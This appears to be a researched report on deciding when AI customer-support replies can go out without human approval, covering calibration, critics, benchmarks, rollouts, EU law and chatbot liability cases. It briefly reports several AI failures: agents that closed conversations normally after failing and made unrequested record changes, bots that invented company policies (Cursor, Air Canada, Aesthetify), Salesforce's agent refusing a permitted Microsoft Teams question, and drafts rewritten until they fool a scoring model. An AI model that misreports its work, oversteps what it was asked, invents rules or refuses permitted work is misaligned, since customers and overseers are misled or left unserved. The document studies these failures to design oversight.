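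The scorer with access to the model's internal state ranked the answers well but was badly underconfident. Alves and Vermeersch corrected the underconfidence by rescaling its scores against graded answers, which cut the calibration error from 0.22 to 0.006 and left the ranking unchanged. This kind of rescaling cannot fix a poor ranking. When a vendor advertises "well-calibrated confidence", the shop should also ask how many replies it could send without review while meeting its own accuracy target.

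Vasquez Ferrer and colleagues recommend asking the model for its confidence, mainly because of the method's calibration. The method ranked marks poorly in their study too, which is consistent with these results. Even the larger models gave a correct mark higher confidence than an incorrect one only 61% to 64% of the time.

Alves and Vermeersch used a very small model, and newer models may be better at detecting their own mistakes. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) tested 15 models, released between early 2024 and mid-2026, on simulated airline support. Recent models' ratings of their own work were better calibrated than older models' and generally separated successes from failures better. On a test of general assistant tasks, this separation had not improved. The airline test had only 26 tasks, and the models rated their work after finishing each task, by which point a real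 refund would already have been sent.

### How T-Tech trains its critic

T-Tech trained its critic on the proposals that workers had accepted or rejected in copilot mode. The critic starts from the same 7-billion-parameter language model as the system that proposes the actions. It takes the conversation, the screen data and the proposed action as input, and was trained to output one word, "accept" or "reject". The probability it assigns to "accept" is the score.

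The team chooses the threshold using proposals that it kept out of training. Workers must have accepted more than a target share, for example 0.9, of the proposals that score above the threshold. This share is the critic's *precision*. The team then adjusts the threshold during live use, while a worker still checks the last step of each session. A rise in rejected last steps is a sign that the critic has let earlier mistakes through.

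Borovkov and colleagues compared the critic with a simpler score, the proposing model's confidence in its own action. Each method let through about 73.5% of acceptable actions, but precision was 74.68% with the critic and 70.84% with the confidence score, a modest gain for adding a second model. Both precision figures are well below 90%, which suggests that the live threshold has to be much stricter than the one in this test. The paper does not report how much the stricter threshold would reduce coverage.

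It does report that, overall, the system completed 45% of sessions without a worker in automation mode. In a one-week experiment with about 15,500 customers in each group, workers' active time per customer was 39% lower than in the fully human workflow. Evaluators who scored samples of the chats found no significant difference in how correctly the two groups' problems were handled. The 45% figure may somewhat overstate the system's success, because a session counts as automated if the customer stops replying, and a later message from the same customer starts a new session.

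A critic trained this way predicts what workers will accept, which isn't always what is correct. Since over a third of T-Tech's rejected proposals were acceptable, the critic probably sends workers some good actions that don't need review. That wastes time but does little harm. Approvals by workers who did not read the draft are more dangerous.

Suppose 15% of the shop's draft replies about refunds to expired cards are wrong, and reviewers catch a third of the errors, about the same share as the doctors caught in Biro's experiment. Reviewers then reject only 5% of these drafts. A critic trained on the log of their decisions gives similar drafts a score of about 95%, so they pass the shop's threshold although only 85% of them are right. Testing the critic on other logged approvals would not reveal that its scores are too high, because the same reviewers made those approvals.

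Sending the drafts back to the same reviewers would not help much either. Reviewers who catch a third of the errors would prevent $3 of the $9 expected loss per draft, which equals the cost of their review. The shop would first need better labels, for instance from a second reading of approved drafts.

### From single actions to whole conversations

T-Tech's threshold applies to each action separately, but customers care whether their whole problem gets solved. Suppose a session has five critical actions and workers would accept each with a probability of 90%. If mistakes occur independently, only 59% of sessions have no mistakes, compared with 90% if all the mistakes fall in the same 10% of sessions. The score for each action is equally well calibrated in both cases.

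Lin, Lan and colleagues (2026) make this point formally in *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents*. In tests of up to 50 steps, they found that errors within a task were related. The models' stated confidence did not consistently predict success better than a baseline that used only the number of steps taken. Averages over all steps also hid overconfidence that appeared late in long tasks. A shop that tests its scores mostly on first replies could therefore miss this overconfidence in longer conversations.

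### Coverage against error rate

A stricter threshold usually makes released replies more accurate but leaves more work for people. With Alves and Vermeersch's best scorer, reducing the permitted error rate from 10% to 3% cut coverage from 85.5% to 38.2%. The trade-off was much harsher in Vasquez Ferrer and colleagues' study of automated marking. With a 5% error limit, their two models' best runs could automate only 11.5% and 19.5% of cases, although both models marked about 79% of answers correctly. Most of the correct marks also had to go to a person because so many errors had high confidence scores.

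Accuracy alone is a poor guide to how much human review a model will need. In *READY or Not*, Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues (2026) compared AI agents that answered audit questions about patients' records. GPT-5.4 was right in 72.8% of cases and Sonnet 5 in 72.5%. To qualify for the same 76% reliability target, GPT-5.4 needed human review of 39.2% of cases, while Sonnet 5 needed it for 29.6%. At 10,000 messages a week, a gap of that size would mean 960 extra reviews.

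Good ranking also concentrates errors in the answers that people review. Alves and Vermeersch's best scorer left 38% of answers for people when the rest were 95% accurate. Of the answers left for people, 43% were wrong, compared with 19% of all answers. Errors that frequent should help keep reviewers alert.

Some systems try to raise coverage by letting the model rewrite a draft until it scores high enough. *Principled Human–AI Collaboration in Agentic Workflows* (Cho and Sun, 2026) shows that this can raise the error rate among released answers, because some of the additional drafts that pass just happen to satisfy the scoring model. It also shows that a stricter threshold does not guarantee fewer errors per released answer. The shop therefore has to measure the error rate for the exact combination of threshold and number of attempts it plans to use.

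Cho and Sun's method does this with expert checks before launch. The system answers trial questions under randomly assigned thresholds, and experts grade the answers that would have gone out. A statistical test then identifies the threshold combinations whose error rate is convincingly below the limit. The test adjusts for the number of combinations tried, since the best of many may have done well only by chance. The company picks the qualifying combination that automates the most replies.

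On questions about financial reports, with a 5% error limit, the average share of questions automated rose from 2.5% to 24.17% as experts graded more answers. About 1.2% of the released answers were wrong. Simple rules that released answers with consistently high scores either exceeded the limit or automated at most 1.3% of questions. The answering and scoring models didn't change, so the gain came entirely from knowing more precisely when to trust them.

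Coverage could be higher on support messages than on marking or financial questions, because many customers ask the same few things. T-Tech's 45% is some evidence for this, but it isn't directly comparable because T-Tech's target is based on what workers accept, while the other studies limit the share of wrong answers.

A threshold can also stop working when the questions change. Alves and Vermeersch tested their best scorer on six sets of questions that were not in its training data. At a fixed threshold, the accuracy of released answers fell from 95% to 88%. A new threshold restored 95% accuracy, but coverage was then only 20.7%, about a third of the earlier figure. Part of the drop occurred because the answering model did worse on the new questions. A shop that started selling furniture would probably face both problems, since its model would be less accurate on furniture returns and its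 critic would not have been trained on them.

### Rules that override the score

The 95% threshold assumes an average loss of $60. For a $2,000 refund that could go to the wrong account, the formula gives 99.85%. To show with 95% confidence that its system is that reliable, the shop would need about 2,000 checked refunds of this kind with no errors. It is easier to send every refund above a fixed amount to a person, whatever the critic's score. A limit like this is worth having anyway when money is involved, because wrong charges and refunds were the most common rule violation in the simulated airline test, even for the newest models.

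Other cases need a person even if the draft is certainly correct. A reply to a customer who threatens to sue may state the returns policy accurately and still weaken the shop's position in court. A customer cancelling her late husband's order may find a correct reply cruel. A critic trained to recognise correct actions does not measure either risk, so the shop has to check the customer's message separately before acting on the critic's score.

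Keyword rules are only partly suited to choosing which replies need a person. A search for "lawyer" misses "see you in small claims", and a search for "dying" flags "I'm dying to try my new headphones". NatWest, a British bank, uses a language model instead. *Helping Customers in Distress* (Atreya, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) describes the bank's chat system for people who report fraud, scams and disputed payments. A separate model checks for signs that a customer is vulnerable or wants to end the chat, and directs them to another channel, such as a specialist team's phone line.

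In tests, over 90% of the handoffs this model triggered were appropriate, and it found over 90% of the cases that needed one. It could miss nearly one case in ten, and the tests relied on a set of trigger phrases, while people in distress may be less explicit. Because a false alarm costs only $3, the shop should set such a detector to escalate even on weak evidence. Wang and colleagues distinguish emotional escalations from technical ones at Taobao, which lets a company check separately whether each kind works.

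The system also needs a clear point at which it decides to escalate. In *Evidence-in-the-Loop*, signals from the conversation can only propose a handoff, and fixed rules then decide whether to make it, using a record of earlier clarifying questions and requests for a person. This prevents one stray keyword from triggering a handoff when the system could have finished the conversation. For threats of self-harm or reports of injury, though, the rules should escalate at the first sign.

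*From Monolithic Blending to Agentic Orchestration* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes an Airbnb support assistant in which one model decides whether to escalate and a smaller model writes the reply. The writing model cannot start or overrule an escalation, and the system logs each decision. Safety checks run before the first model starts and again before the reply is sent. On about 1,000 replayed customer messages, 97.3% of escalation decisions were correct, compared with 96.3% under the old design, in which a single model did everything.

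In a live test, the share of replies that handed the customer over fell from 5.60% to 3.08%, and the share that only suggested a handoff fell from 9.56% to 2.49%. The number of cases that reached Airbnb's staff stayed about the same, so the earlier handoff replies had probably often not led to a person. A company that counts escalations by searching its replies for phrases such as "I'll connect you with a colleague" would overestimate how many customers reached a person.

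## When a category of messages can go out without approval

The shop uses a confidence score to sort individual drafts, but it also has to decide which kinds of message can skip approval. Companies usually decide this for a whole *category* of similar requests, such as questions about delivery status. Before automating a category, the shop can test it by carefully checking several hundred drafts and counting the errors.

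### Delivery questions and refused refunds

A category is suited to autonomous replies if its messages are frequent and similar, the right answer can be looked up in a record, and a wrong reply does little harm and is easy to correct. Frequency matters because common requests take up most of the reviewers' time and supply enough cases for a test. If the messages are also similar, the test results are a good guide to how later ones will be handled.

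The table compares two of the shop's categories, with assumed volumes and losses.

| | Delivery status | Refused refund |
|---|---|---|
| Messages per week | 3,000 | 100 |
| Differences between cases | Small | Large |
| Source of the right answer | The carrier's tracking record | The order record, the returns policy and the customer's own account |
| After a wrong reply | The customer notices when no parcel arrives | The customer may believe the reply and give up |
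| Average loss from a wrong reply | $5 | $60 |

If a shop wrongly refuses to pay a customer and she believes the refusal, she has no reason to write again. The shop could still pay her later, but it never learns that it owes her money.

The shop could let the AI agent grant refunds under $50 when the order record shows that the parcel came back in time, and have it send every proposed refusal to a worker. A mistaken grant would then cost the shop less than $50, and the payment would appear in its accounts.

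Rules about who qualifies for what also make a task harder for the model. In *CRM-Agent-Bench* (2026), a test of AI agents that operate business software, every model's success rate was 8.8 to 20 percentage points lower on tasks with policy constraints.

The software that sorts messages into categories makes mistakes too. "Where is my parcel? The funeral was yesterday" is a delivery question by topic, but a cheerful tracking update would be a terrible answer. So the shop has to test on the messages its software actually puts in the category, rather than on typical ones picked by hand.

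### How many error-free cases are enough

Suppose the shop checks $n$ delivery replies and finds no errors. If the true error rate is $u$ and the cases are independent, the chance of such a clean result is $(1-u)^n$. The 95% upper bound is the error rate at which that chance falls to 5%:

$$(1-u)^n = 0.05, \qquad\text{so}\qquad u \approx \frac{3}{n}.$$

If the shop checks 300 cases and finds no errors, it can be 95% confident that the error rate is below 1%. It needs 3,000 error-free cases to be equally confident that the rate is below 0.1%. Each error it finds raises the number of cases required.

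| Errors found | Upper bound | Cases needed for 1% | Cases needed for 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.0/n | 300 | 3,000 |
| 1 | 4.7/n | 470 | 4,700 |
| 2 | 6.3/n | 630 | 6,300 |

How low the rate has to be depends on what approval costs and prevents. By the earlier formula, approval stops paying for itself when the error rate falls below

$$\frac{w\,t}{c\,L}.$$

If a routine check costs 20 cents and catches half of the errors, this limit is 8% for delivery questions and about 0.7% for refused refunds. The shop would need 38 error-free cases to drop approval for delivery questions and 450 to drop it for refused refunds. At 100 refusals a week, collecting 450 would take more than a month, and a single error would extend the test to about seven weeks.

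These figures assume that the people who check the test cases find every error. If it takes five minutes to compare a reply with the order and the policy, 300 checks cost $600 and 3,000 cost $6,000. The shop might be tempted to use its approval log instead, since reviewers have already read those drafts. But if reviewers catch only 60% of errors, the upper bound rises from $3/n$ to

$$\frac{3}{0.6\,n}=\frac{5}{n}.$$

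A run of 300 approvals without a correction then shows only that the error rate is below 1.7%. To show that it is below 1%, the shop needs 500, or 900 if reviewers catch a third of errors, as the doctors did in Biro's experiment.

Even this adjustment assumes that reviewers have the same chance of noticing every error. If the whole team believes that the shop still accepts returns for 30 days, nobody will correct a draft that gives the old deadline, no matter how many drafts they review.

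The shop should also set its limit before it sees any results, as *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) recommends. A category with a true error rate of 1% has about a 5% chance of getting through 300 cases without an error. If the shop tests 20 such categories, it can expect about one to pass by luck.

### Cases that the test does not cover

Suppose one delivery question in 300 is about a parcel held by customs, and the AI agent gets every one of these wrong. A random sample of 300 questions has a 37% chance of including none of them. A larger sample might not help, because these errors add only 0.3 percentage points to the category's error rate. The category could meet a 1% error limit while ten customers a week received a wrong answer.

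The shop can test such subtypes separately, but rare ones provide very little evidence. Six customs cases without an error would be consistent with an error rate as high as 39%. It is easier to have the software send every message about a parcel with a customs hold to a worker.

The test is also weaker if the cases are too similar. If the shop takes all 300 from a week when a storm delayed most deliveries, most of them will test the same answer. The shop should draw cases from several weeks, ideally including a sale or a holiday.

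A clean result also applies only to the policy, model and software in place during the test. If the shop shortens its return period from 30 to 14 days, 3,000 correct replies about the old period are no evidence that the AI agent will apply the new one. The shop then has to require approval for replies to return questions again until it has tested the agent on the new policy.

### Succeeding once and succeeding every time

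An AI agent with a 95% chance of handling each case correctly has only a 66% chance of getting eight in a row right, since $0.95^8\approx 0.66$. A category with thousands of messages a week receives eight within minutes.

Researchers measure this kind of reliability by giving a model the same task several times and counting it as solved only if every attempt succeeds. The measure comes from τ-bench, a set of simulated customer-service conversations. According to *Beyond pass@1* (2026), GPT-4o, an older model, completed 61% of τ-bench's retail tasks on a single attempt but only 25% when all eight attempts had to succeed.

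If every task had been equally hard, GPT-4o would have succeeded eight times in a row on 2% of them. It did much better because it succeeded nearly every time on some tasks and failed repeatedly on others. For a company choosing which categories to automate, an average success rate of 95% could mean that the AI agent fails at random in 5% of all cases, or that it always succeeds in 19 categories and always fails in one. In the second case, the company could automate the 19 categories and keep people on the other one.

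In *One Success Isn't Reliability*, Li, Ko and colleagues (2026) ran a much larger test of this kind. They gave 18 models 507 simulated tasks from online retail, travel booking, car insurance and staff support, with 20 attempts at each. An attempt succeeded only if it left the company's records exactly as they should be. The table shows four of the models.

| Model | Success on one attempt | Estimated success 20 times running | Tasks always solved | Tasks never solved |
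|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 66.5% | 47.5% | 241 | 106 |
| GPT-5.4 | 65.4% | 30.6% | 128 | 45 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 58.3% | 46.9% | 231 | 147 |
| Kimi-K3 | 57.4% | 17.6% | 68 | 31 |

Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.4 have almost the same average, but Opus 5 succeeded on every attempt at nearly twice as many tasks. GPT-6 Astra did too, although its average is seven points lower than GPT-5.4's. For replies sent without approval, the shop would do better with GPT-6 Astra than with GPT-5.4, provided it could work out which requests the model always gets right. If a person reviews the replies, GPT-5.4 might be the better choice, because it failed every attempt on fewer tasks and the reviewer could discard its bad attempts.

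Success rates also varied by industry, averaging 58.8% on retail tasks and 33.2% on car insurance tasks across 14 models. Li and colleagues suggest that models did better on retail because they are more familiar with standard shopping procedures. The retail policy was also the shortest, at 945 words, compared with 3,684 for travel bookings. Opus 5 succeeded in 80.7% of attempts at retail tasks but 50.0% of attempts at booking tasks.

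Failed attempts often looked like successful ones. Of nearly 80,000 failures, 81% ended with a normal closing message after the model had changed something in the records, and 43% included a change that nobody had asked for. Anyone who checks a test case therefore has to compare the order record before and after the conversation, not just read the conversation.

Models do even worse when the rules are spread over many documents. *τ-Knowledge* (Shi, Zytek and colleagues, 2026) tests them in a simulated bank with 698 help articles and internal procedures, on 97 tasks that require an average of about 19 of those documents. In one task, a customer who has lost her wallet asks the bank to freeze a card, but the card's rules and her recent transactions mean that the AI agent has to cancel it. When the test came out in March 2026, the best model, GPT-5.2, completed 25.5% of the tasks on one attempt.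 Even when the researchers gave the models the right documents, the best result was 39.7%, so most of the difficulty lay in applying the rules.

*τ-knowledge*, a later update from Sierra, which helped develop the test, reports that GPT-5.5 leads with 37.4% on one attempt and 20.6% on four in a row. GPT-5.2 scored 9.3% on four in a row. On the older retail, airline and telecom tests, leading models routinely exceed 80% on one attempt. These results suggest that banks have much less reason to let an AI agent handle a request to freeze a card on its own than retailers have to let one answer a question about a parcel, though the two may sound equally simple.

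None of these percentages predicts the shop's own error rate. Benchmark designers pick difficult tasks because easy ones wouldn't show which models are better. Some tasks are also faulty. *τ-bench (airline, original)*, a benchmark page hosted by Princeton University, lists problems in 24 of the 50 airline tasks, including incorrect answer keys.

Results also depend on who sets up the AI agent. Shi, Dhandhania and colleagues (2026), in *τ^τ-Bench*, asked AI coding tools to build customer-service agents from a business's records and a client's requirements. The best of these agents passed 23.9% of simulated conversations, while agents written by experts passed 82.2%. A vendor's score for a model is therefore weak evidence of how the shop's version will perform.

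### T-Tech's four stages

T-Tech removed approval step by step, and Borovkov and colleagues report that a new procedure reached partial automation within two weeks. In the first stage, *logging*, software records what workers see and do, typically for a week or at least one business cycle. In the second, *copilot mode*, a worker approves each critical action. In the third, *calibration*, the critic replaces that approval, but a worker still reviews the end of every session and fixes any earlier mistakes before closing it. In the last, *automation*, some sessions close without this final review.

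The largest change for customers comes at calibration, when a worker reviews the end of a session. By then the customer has already read the AI agent's earlier messages, so the worker can correct a record or write again but cannot stop those messages from being sent.

T-Tech groups chats by topic, trains a separate model and critic for each group, and decides for each group whether replies can go out without approval. Small groups stay in copilot mode because they have too few examples for a reliable critic. The company returns a larger group to copilot mode if its results get worse.

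The team tested the automated system in three experiments, each of which randomly assigned customers to one of two arrangements. The main measure was the time workers actively spent per customer.

| Automation compared with | Customers per group | Length | Worker time per customer | Reported change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Workers without AI | 15,500 | 7 days | 227.37 → 139.15 seconds | −39% |
| A scripted chatbot, with workers as backup | 77,000 | 32 days | 124.67 → 104.72 seconds | −16% |
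| The same system with a worker's final check | 17,000 | 7 days | 187.66 → 150.13 seconds | −25% |

The last percentage doesn't match its averages. A fall from 187.66 to 150.13 seconds is 20%. The 25% figure comes from dividing the 37.5-second saving by the new time instead of the old one.

The time saved depends heavily on what the company used before. Automation saved 88 seconds per customer compared with workers alone, but only 20 seconds compared with the scripted chatbot, which already handled many common questions. A company that already has a decent chatbot should expect the smaller saving.

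Removing the final check saved about 38 seconds. If that figure is comparable with the 88 seconds saved overall, T-Tech got more than half of the time savings while a person still reviewed the end of every session. This is a rough estimate because the experiments covered different customers, but it suggests that a cautious company can stop at calibration and keep much of the savings.

Correctness ratings did not change significantly in any of the three experiments. Trained evaluators scored chats from 0 to 100 without knowing how T-Tech had handled them. They sampled 400 chats per segment each day, which gives a margin of error of about 3 points on a daily average.

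That is good evidence against a general decline in quality, but it would not reveal rare, very harmful replies. If 1% of chats went from a perfect score to zero, the average would fall by only 1 point, which is less than the margin of error of about 1.6 points on the difference between two groups, even with a week of samples. A company worried about such replies has to count them separately.

Some actions were ready for automation before others. The acceptance rate was 86.73% for clicks and 50.81% for messages, and Borovkov and colleagues call writing the main obstacle to further automation. The system completed 45% of sessions without a worker, but they do not report how many of these included a message the model wrote. If most of these sessions consisted of clicks and standard texts, the 45% figure is little evidence of how well the system handles categories that need a written explanation.

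### Salesforce's rollout

Salesforce, a business-software company, limited how many customers could use its AI agent, Agentforce, instead of which kinds of action it could take. Salesforce's *When AI Agents Join the Customer Support Team* describes how the company introduced Agentforce on its help site in autumn 2024. In the first week of a planned four-week rollout, only 10% of logged-in users could use it. They had fewer than 150 conversations, and the team read them manually.

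Even if all 150 had been correct, the team could have shown only that the error rate was below 2%. But the early conversations included several mistakes. When customers mentioned "live chat", which is also a Salesforce product, the AI agent treated this as a request to talk to a person. After it recommended a competitor's product to one customer, the team told it not to discuss competitors, and it then refused to answer a question about connecting Salesforce to Microsoft Teams. It also used release notes from 2018 to answer a question about a recent update.

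A reviewer could have stopped the competitor recommendation, but nobody at the shop would have thought to create a test category for it. The Microsoft Teams refusal shows that a new instruction can break replies that used to be right, so the shop should repeat its tests after a correction.

A few weeks after launch, Salesforce chief executive Marc Benioff told the team that it was being too conservative, and the company sped up the rollout. Ten months after launch, Agentforce was handling 45,000 conversations a week, and Salesforce put its resolution rate at around 85%. Salesforce was writing about a product it sells, and it did not define a resolved conversation or give an error rate. The resolved conversations could include some in which the customer received a wrong answer and left.

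Other conditions also made it safer for Salesforce to start early. Customers chose whether to use Agentforce, and the system passed them to a person if they asked for one or seemed frustrated. At that time, it mostly explained how to do things, and Salesforce was still planning to let it act on a customer's behalf. A wrong explanation can waste an hour, but a system that issues refunds or closes accounts can do more damage before anyone reads the conversation.

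Limiting the number of customers reduces the total harm but not the risk to each person. If 1% of the shop's automatic delivery replies were wrong, a 10% rollout would send 3 wrong replies a week instead of 30, but each customer in the trial would still face the same 1% risk. The method therefore suits categories where a single error is tolerable. T-Tech's restrictions on actions and topics protect better against one very expensive mistake.

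### Moving early or keeping approval

Requiring approval for replies to delivery questions costs the shop $600 a week, at 20 cents a check, and makes 3,000 customers wait longer for an answer. If reviewers approve most drafts at a glance, the shop gets very little protection in return. Removing approval from easy categories also gives reviewers more time for drafts that need thought.

Supporters of an early start also argue that a company learns more from real customers than from tests. Salesforce's staff were surprised that conversations ran to eight or ten turns, with many follow-up questions. But draft-and-approve exposes a system to real customers too, and a reviewer would have noticed the confusion over "live chat" before it affected anyone. The only thing a company can't learn from draft-and-approve is how people behave when replies arrive immediately and no worker takes part, and a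 small trial is enough to find that out.

The main reason to keep approval is that the AI agent can repeat its mistakes. If it misreads a new carrier status, it can send the same wrong answer to hundreds of people in a day. Reviewers might each miss the error several times, but one would probably notice it eventually and tell the others. Customers also adapt to automation. If people discover that the AI agent refunds every "damaged" item under $50, the shop will receive more such claims, and a smaller share of them will be honest. The test cases can't show this because they were collected before customers knew.

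The shop refuses few refunds, so even a five-minute check of each refusal costs only $200 a week. Automating refusals would save little, and each mistake could cost $60. Automating replies to delivery questions would save more, and mistakes would cost less. The shop has a good case for automating those replies as soon as they pass a careful test, but it doesn't need to rush to automate refusals.

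A company cannot use a single accuracy figure to make this decision for all its messages. If OpenAI's 98% figure for first sales emails meant that 2% of replies were wrong, that error rate would be well within the shop's 8% limit for delivery questions but about three times its limit for refused refunds.

### Legal conditions in the EU

Two sets of EU rules become more important when a company removes the reviewer. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) restricts decisions that software makes alone and that have legal or similarly significant effects on a person. A company may make such decisions if they are necessary for a contract, a law authorises them or the person has explicitly agreed. When it relies on a contract or consent, it must let the person contest the decision and ask for human intervention.

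Refusing a refund that the law entitles a customer to, or closing her bank account, could be such a decision, but telling her when her parcel will arrive is not. Keeping a reviewer in name only doesn't avoid the rule, because European data protection authorities require meaningful human involvement. A worker who approves refusals without reading them probably doesn't meet that requirement.

These restrictions may change. The European Commission has proposed GDPR amendments that would significantly alter the rules on automated decisions, according to Steptoe's *The European Commission published its proposed reform of the EU data protection*. An early draft by the member states appeared to drop the changes to Article 22, according to *Assessment of the first draft* (2026) by EDRi, a digital-rights group. The member states agreed their position on 21 October 2026 (Council of the EU, *Digital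 rulebook*, 2026) and then had to negotiate the proposal with the European Parliament (White, *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus*). The existing Article 22 applies until the Council and Parliament agree on a new text and it takes effect.

The other rules come from Article 50 of the AI Act, which has applied since 2 August 2026, according to the European Commission's *Guidelines on transparency obligations for providers and deployers of AI systems* (2026). Under the main duty, as summarised in Lexology's *European Commission Publishes Final Guidelines on AI Transparency Obligations*, providers of AI systems that interact directly with people must make sure those people know they are dealing with AI, unless this is obvious from the context. Ropes & Gray's *You talkin to me* notes that the EU postponed many of the Act's other obligations but left those in Article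 50 largely unchanged.

Providers must also mark AI-generated text in a form that software can detect. Systems on the market before 2 August had until 2 December 2026 to comply, according to Lewis Silkin's *Council of the EU gives AI Omnibus final green light* (2026), so the duty now covers old and new systems.

Under draft-and-approve, a worker decides what the customer receives, so it is less clear that the customer is interacting directly with an AI system. Once the system replies by itself, there is little doubt. A shop that has been sending approved drafts under its workers' names should therefore change the signature before it stops requiring approval.

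## Errors in replies that nobody checked

The damage from an unchecked wrong reply depends on the kind of error. The table lists six kinds, each with an example from the shop and the information that would reveal the error.

| Error | Example at the shop | What would reveal it |
|---|---|---|
| Invented policy | "You can't return headphones after opening the box", when the shop has no such rule | The full set of current policies |
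| Unintended promise | An offer to refund the difference if the price falls next month | The policies, and a list of who may make exceptions |
| False confirmation | "I have issued your refund", when nobody has | The payment record |
| Closed or looping case | The same advice for the fourth time, after which the system marks the case as solved | The whole conversation |
| Disclosure | Another customer's address in a delivery update | The verified identity of the person writing |
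| Manipulation | A refund that depends on how the customer worded her message and not on what happened to the order | The order record, checked separately from the message |

The best-known cases, at Air Canada and at the software company behind Cursor, both involve false statements about a company's own rules.

### Air Canada's refund rule

*Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a small-claims decision by British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, concerns an incorrect reply from the chatbot on Air Canada's website. Jake Moffatt's grandmother died on 11 November 2022, and Moffatt asked the chatbot about reduced fares for bereaved passengers the same day. The chatbot replied that passengers who had "already travelled" could still apply "within 90 days of the date your ticket was issued". The reply linked to a page with the airline's actual rule, which did not allow applications after travel.

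Moffatt bought flights from Vancouver to Toronto and back for C$1,630.36 and applied for the discount on 17 November. Weeks of emails followed. On 5 February 2023, Moffatt sent the airline a screenshot of the chatbot's reply, and three days later a representative admitted that it contained "misleading words". That was 89 days after the chatbot sent it. Air Canada still did not pay the difference, although it later told the tribunal that it had offered a $200 coupon.

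In February 2024, the tribunal ordered Air Canada to pay C$812.02, made up of $650.88 in damages, $36.14 in interest and $125 in fees. The airline could have avoided the interest, the fees and the staff time by paying the difference when it admitted the mistake. The order came to about US$600 at the time, enough for about 3,000 of the shop's 20-cent checks.

Moffatt won for negligent misrepresentation, which requires that a company owed the customer a duty of care and carelessly made a false or misleading statement, and that the customer reasonably relied on it and lost money. Air Canada argued that it was not liable for information from its representatives, including a chatbot. The tribunal called this "a remarkable submission" and held that the chatbot was part of the airline's website. It also rejected the argument that Moffatt could have found the right rule by following the link, because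 a customer has no reason to trust one part of a website more than another.

The tribunal did not decide whether contract terms could have protected Air Canada, because the airline mentioned such terms but never submitted them. The airline also gave no information about how its chatbot operated. *A customer support AI went rogue* (Goldman, 2025) quotes an executive who groups the case with *hallucinations*, the false but fluent statements that language models sometimes produce. But the reply could equally have been prewritten text that nobody had updated. In that case, one employee could have found the error before any customer saw it by comparing the text with the policy page once.

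A reviewer who opened the linked page would have seen the contradiction immediately. A busy reviewer might not have opened it, since most of the doctors in Biro's experiment missed outdated vaccination advice. Moffatt also phoned Air Canada on the day of the first booking, and a representative quoted a reduced fare of about $380 per flight. The tribunal had no evidence that the representative mentioned when passengers had to apply.

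### Cursor's login policy

Cursor is an AI programming tool made by Anysphere. In April 2025, some users found that the software logged them out when they switched between computers. One of them wrote to customer support and received an email from "Sam", an AI system. According to eWeek, the email said that Cursor works with "one device per subscription as a core security feature", but Cursor had no such policy.

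The user posted about the exchange on Reddit and Hacker News, and other users said they were cancelling their subscriptions. Cofounder Michael Truell then wrote on Reddit that the policy did not exist and that the reply came from "a front-line AI support bot". Slashdot's *Cursor AI's Own Support Bot Hallucinated Its Usage Policy*, quoting *The Register*, gives the likely cause of the logouts as a *race condition* (a bug whose effect depends on which of several operations finishes first) that created unwanted sessions on slow connections. Anysphere fixed the bug, refunded the user who raised the problem and began labelling AI-written support emails.

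All this took about a week, while Air Canada took three months to admit its error. Cursor's customers are programmers who discuss the product in public, so they could quickly find out whether others had received the same explanation, whereas Air Canada's passenger was arguing alone by email.

Nobody has published the number of cancellations. Any losses did not hold the company back for long. Goldman reported talks that April to value it at nearly $10 billion, and in December Nolan (2025), in *Cursor developed an internal AI help desk*, described it as a $29 billion company. Anysphere also continued to automate support, and Truell said an AI help desk now handled 80% of its own employees' requests. That is an easier setting than customer support, because an employee who gets a strange answer can ask a colleague.

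The invented rule also hid the bug. Customers who believed the logouts were deliberate had no reason to give the engineers the descriptions they needed of what had happened on the customers' computers. At the shop, an AI agent that explained a failed payment as "a new security limit" would similarly hide the bug from whoever maintains the checkout page.

A reviewer would have had a harder job here than at Air Canada. No page contradicted the reply, so the reviewer would have had to know that no such policy existed. The company had also just changed how it secured login sessions, which made the explanation plausible. An experienced worker would probably have stopped the email, but a new one might well have approved it. No document contained the right answer, because nobody had found the bug yet. The best reply would have been that the company did not know the cause and was passing the report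 to an engineer.

The shop could require every statement of policy to cite a passage in its current rules, and have software block any reply without a citation. This would probably have stopped the Cursor email, but it would not have helped at Air Canada, where the reply linked to the right page and still contradicted it.

### Specialist titles and a promise of 100,000 yuan

In 2026, the Higher Regional Court of Hamm in Germany went further than the Canadian tribunal in explaining why a company is responsible for its chatbot. Verbraucherzentrale NRW, a German consumer organisation, has published the judgment. The case concerned Aesthetify, which offers beauty treatments and whose two directors are doctors known from television as Dr. Rick and Dr. Nick. In April 2025, someone asked the chatbot on the company's website whether the two were specialists in plastic surgery. It said they were and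 offered an appointment. When asked about their titles in different words, it gave them two more specialist titles, neither of which exists.

Neither director had a specialist qualification, and the company's website had never said they did. The website did advertise the qualifications of other doctors who worked or had worked there, so the chatbot may have given those doctors' titles to the directors. If so, the error occurred even though the source documents were correct.

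A consumer association sent Aesthetify a warning a week after the chatbot's answers. The company switched the chatbot off at once. It then instructed the chatbot to answer such questions neutrally and added a filter that blocks the German word for a medical specialist. The filter presumably also blocks true answers about doctors who do have the title. But the company refused to pay the association's costs of €260 or to sign a binding promise not to repeat the claims. The court ordered it to pay the costs and banned the claims, with a fine of up to €250,000 for each further violation.

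Aesthetify had argued that the chatbot worked autonomously, so its answers did not come from any human decision. The court replied that the company had decided to use the chatbot and could control it, as the quick repair had shown. It also said the company should have expected patients to ask about qualifications and should have tested those questions before launch. The fact that people know chatbots make mistakes did not help the company, because the judges thought many consumers trust a computer's answer more than a person's, believing that machines make fewer errors.

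DLA Piper's *The emerging common law of chatbots* (2026) compares the two rulings and suggests a possible trend towards strict liability, under which a company is responsible for a false statement even if it took care. That reading may be too strong for the Canadian case, where the tribunal found carelessness. The law firm also notes that neither ruling comes from a high-level court, that the German one is open to appeal, and that no similar case appeared to have been decided in the United States by June 2026. A 2025 California law already prevents companies from using the defence that an AI system caused the harm autonomously, though they can still argue that they could not have foreseen it.

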